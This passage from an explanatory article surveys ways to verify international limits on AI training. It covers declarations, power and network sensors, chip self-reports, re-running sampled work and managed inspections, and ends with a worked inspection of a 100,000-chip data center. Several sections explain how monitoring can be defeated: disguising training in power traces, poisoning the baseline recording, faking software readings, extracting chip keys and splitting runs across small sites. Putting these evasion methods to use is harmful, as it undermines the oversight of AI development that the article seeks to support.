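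Under a reporting rule, the host government would declare its data centers, their chips and their purposes. Reports expose little and don't detect violations by themselves, but other countries can check them. If satellite images show a large undeclared data center, the omission is a violation regardless of how the chips were used. Officials could also confirm a declaration by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established but also relatively invasive.

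### Sensors and network taps

While training a large model, chips alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter that detects this cycle in a data center's electricity supply. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

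They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the work done in each cycle worked, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. These are good results for such a cheap and unobtrusive device, but nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

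A test on real hardware followed in November. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, mostly answering requests. The monitor then flagged anything that differed from that record. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so officials would need another way to decide which ones to investigate.

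The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss all the training in one test. Someone from the monitoring side would therefore need to supervise the recording, which requires the kind of access the sensor was supposed to reduce.

Network traffic also shows whether chips are training a model or serving users. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while separate copies of a finished model can answer users without communicating. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on four chips in two machines. Each second, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. The paper proposed a cap of one megabyte a second,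 which was also enough for generating images and video. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic by about 99% but still produced obvious bursts.

A cap reveals the volume of traffic without revealing its content. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their monitor as software on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily fake the readings. They also warn that a cap may not stop reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, because most of that work looks like serving users.

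A network tap can also store a fingerprint of each data packet, a short code that changes if anyone alters the packet. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the code. The engineering firm Amodo Design reports in *Network Traffic Hashing* that its prototype kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were much smaller. Links in leading data centers already run at twice that speed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps where a data center connects to the outside world, which would keep foreign equipment away from individual chips.

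### Reports from the chips

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, since a quick reply means it is nearby. It would sign each reply with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. A secure version would reveal only a general location and spare both governments many visits.

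Chips can also report on their own activity. In a 2026 test by Rahman and Tajdari, which Kimpson describes, readings from nine types of chip identified training 98% of the time. The rate fell to 43% when the training was disguised in the most effective way. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared work, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

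### Repeating the work and visiting the site

Monitors can check an operator's records by rerunning a random sample of the recorded work. If the declared model produces the same output from the same input, the record is probably true. Small rounding differences used to complicate this, because an operator could blame them for a mismatch or use them to hide information. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes that excuse by showing that monitors can reproduce modern systems' outputs exactly once they know certain settings.

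The two sides still need equipment they trust. An Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), proposes a data center that both sides have verified, alongside monitoring hardware at the sites themselves. It estimates that checks on data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids the need for shared machines by having each side repeat the work on its own and compare results.

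Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots that began producing evidence about such systems in 2026. Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a government-funded team that is trying to defeat monitoring equipment on racks of H100s and publishes both its successes and its failures.

Managed access means inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The operator might cover screens and keep inspectors away from model code while they count chips and check seals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted visits to missile sites, and American law could allow similar visits to data centers with consent or a warrant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't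 provide continuous monitoring.

### Checking a data center that serves users

Suppose an American company declares a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that only runs existing models for customers. Chinese officials want to confirm that it isn't training a new one. The following procedure combines Cankaya's design with a limit on traffic:

1. Chinese inspectors visit with American escorts, count the chips and check that the network divides them into groups of 128. Chips within a group can communicate quickly, but the connections between groups are too slow for efficient joint training.
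2. Both sides examine and seal the taps, which fingerprint the traffic entering and leaving each group. Power meters provide a separate record of activity.
3. The Chinese side picks some of the recorded answers at random. The company must supply the original requests and the model that answered them, and the requests and answers must match the stored fingerprints.
4. Two machines in a sealed room at the site, one trusted by each government, repeat the work. Neither has an outside connection. The Chinese officials learn only whether the results match, and both sides then wipe the machines' memory.
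5. The officials estimate how much chip time the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time available.

Random sampling makes the fourth step practical. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 records at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

The final step matters because a company could answer every request honestly and still train a model with the remaining chip time. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, nearly all the chip time this data center has in a month. If the officials could account for 95% of the chip time, a hidden run of that size would take about a year and a half on the remaining 5%.

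The limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues is much harder to check. A run of that size needs only about 1% of the data center's monthly chip time. One group of 128 chips could complete it in about seven and a half months without sending any training data through the slow connections. The same group would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶. A government that wants to keep inspectors at a distance therefore has a practical reason to prefer a higher limit, though that may allow more dangerous models.

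If the system works, the Chinese government learns how many chips the company has and roughly how busy they are, but sees neither the model's weights nor customers' requests. The main risk is that the Chinese machine in the sealed room briefly holds both. The design in Cankaya's overview relies on physical monitoring and memory wiping to stop leaks, but Amodo is still developing a reliable way to wipe memory. An American company might reasonably refuse to load its best model until that is ready.

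### Hidden sites and foreign equipment

Even very good monitoring of declared data centers does nothing about undeclared ones. If the world had ten million advanced AI chips and investigators found 98.5% of them, the missing 150,000 would outnumber the chips in the example data center. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Additional Research for Plan A* that it is still substantially uncertain about covert projects.

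A government could also divide a training run among several sites that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip site that might take part in such a run, and conclude that officials may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Weapons are even harder to monitor. According to the Oxford-led report, detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, which is a problem for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

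Whistleblowers may be the best source on hidden sites, since a large secret project needs many staff. But a whistleblower program would encourage citizens to report their own government's violations to foreigners. Some governments would call that espionage, and a promise to protect whistleblowers would be hard to enforce.

Monitoring equipment can also create the dependence that supporters of AI sovereignty want to avoid. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks for exported chips. Nvidia denied that anyone could control its chips remotely. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese monitoring device in Virginia. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical devices and let the other side choose some to install and others to take apart. *US-China Verification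 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also discusses how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust.

Countries that make neither the chips nor the monitors would have less protection. A device that can report a violation might also be able to shut down the chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Kenya, for example, would need to be one of those parties for its own data centers. Otherwise, it would depend on the United States and China to leave them running.
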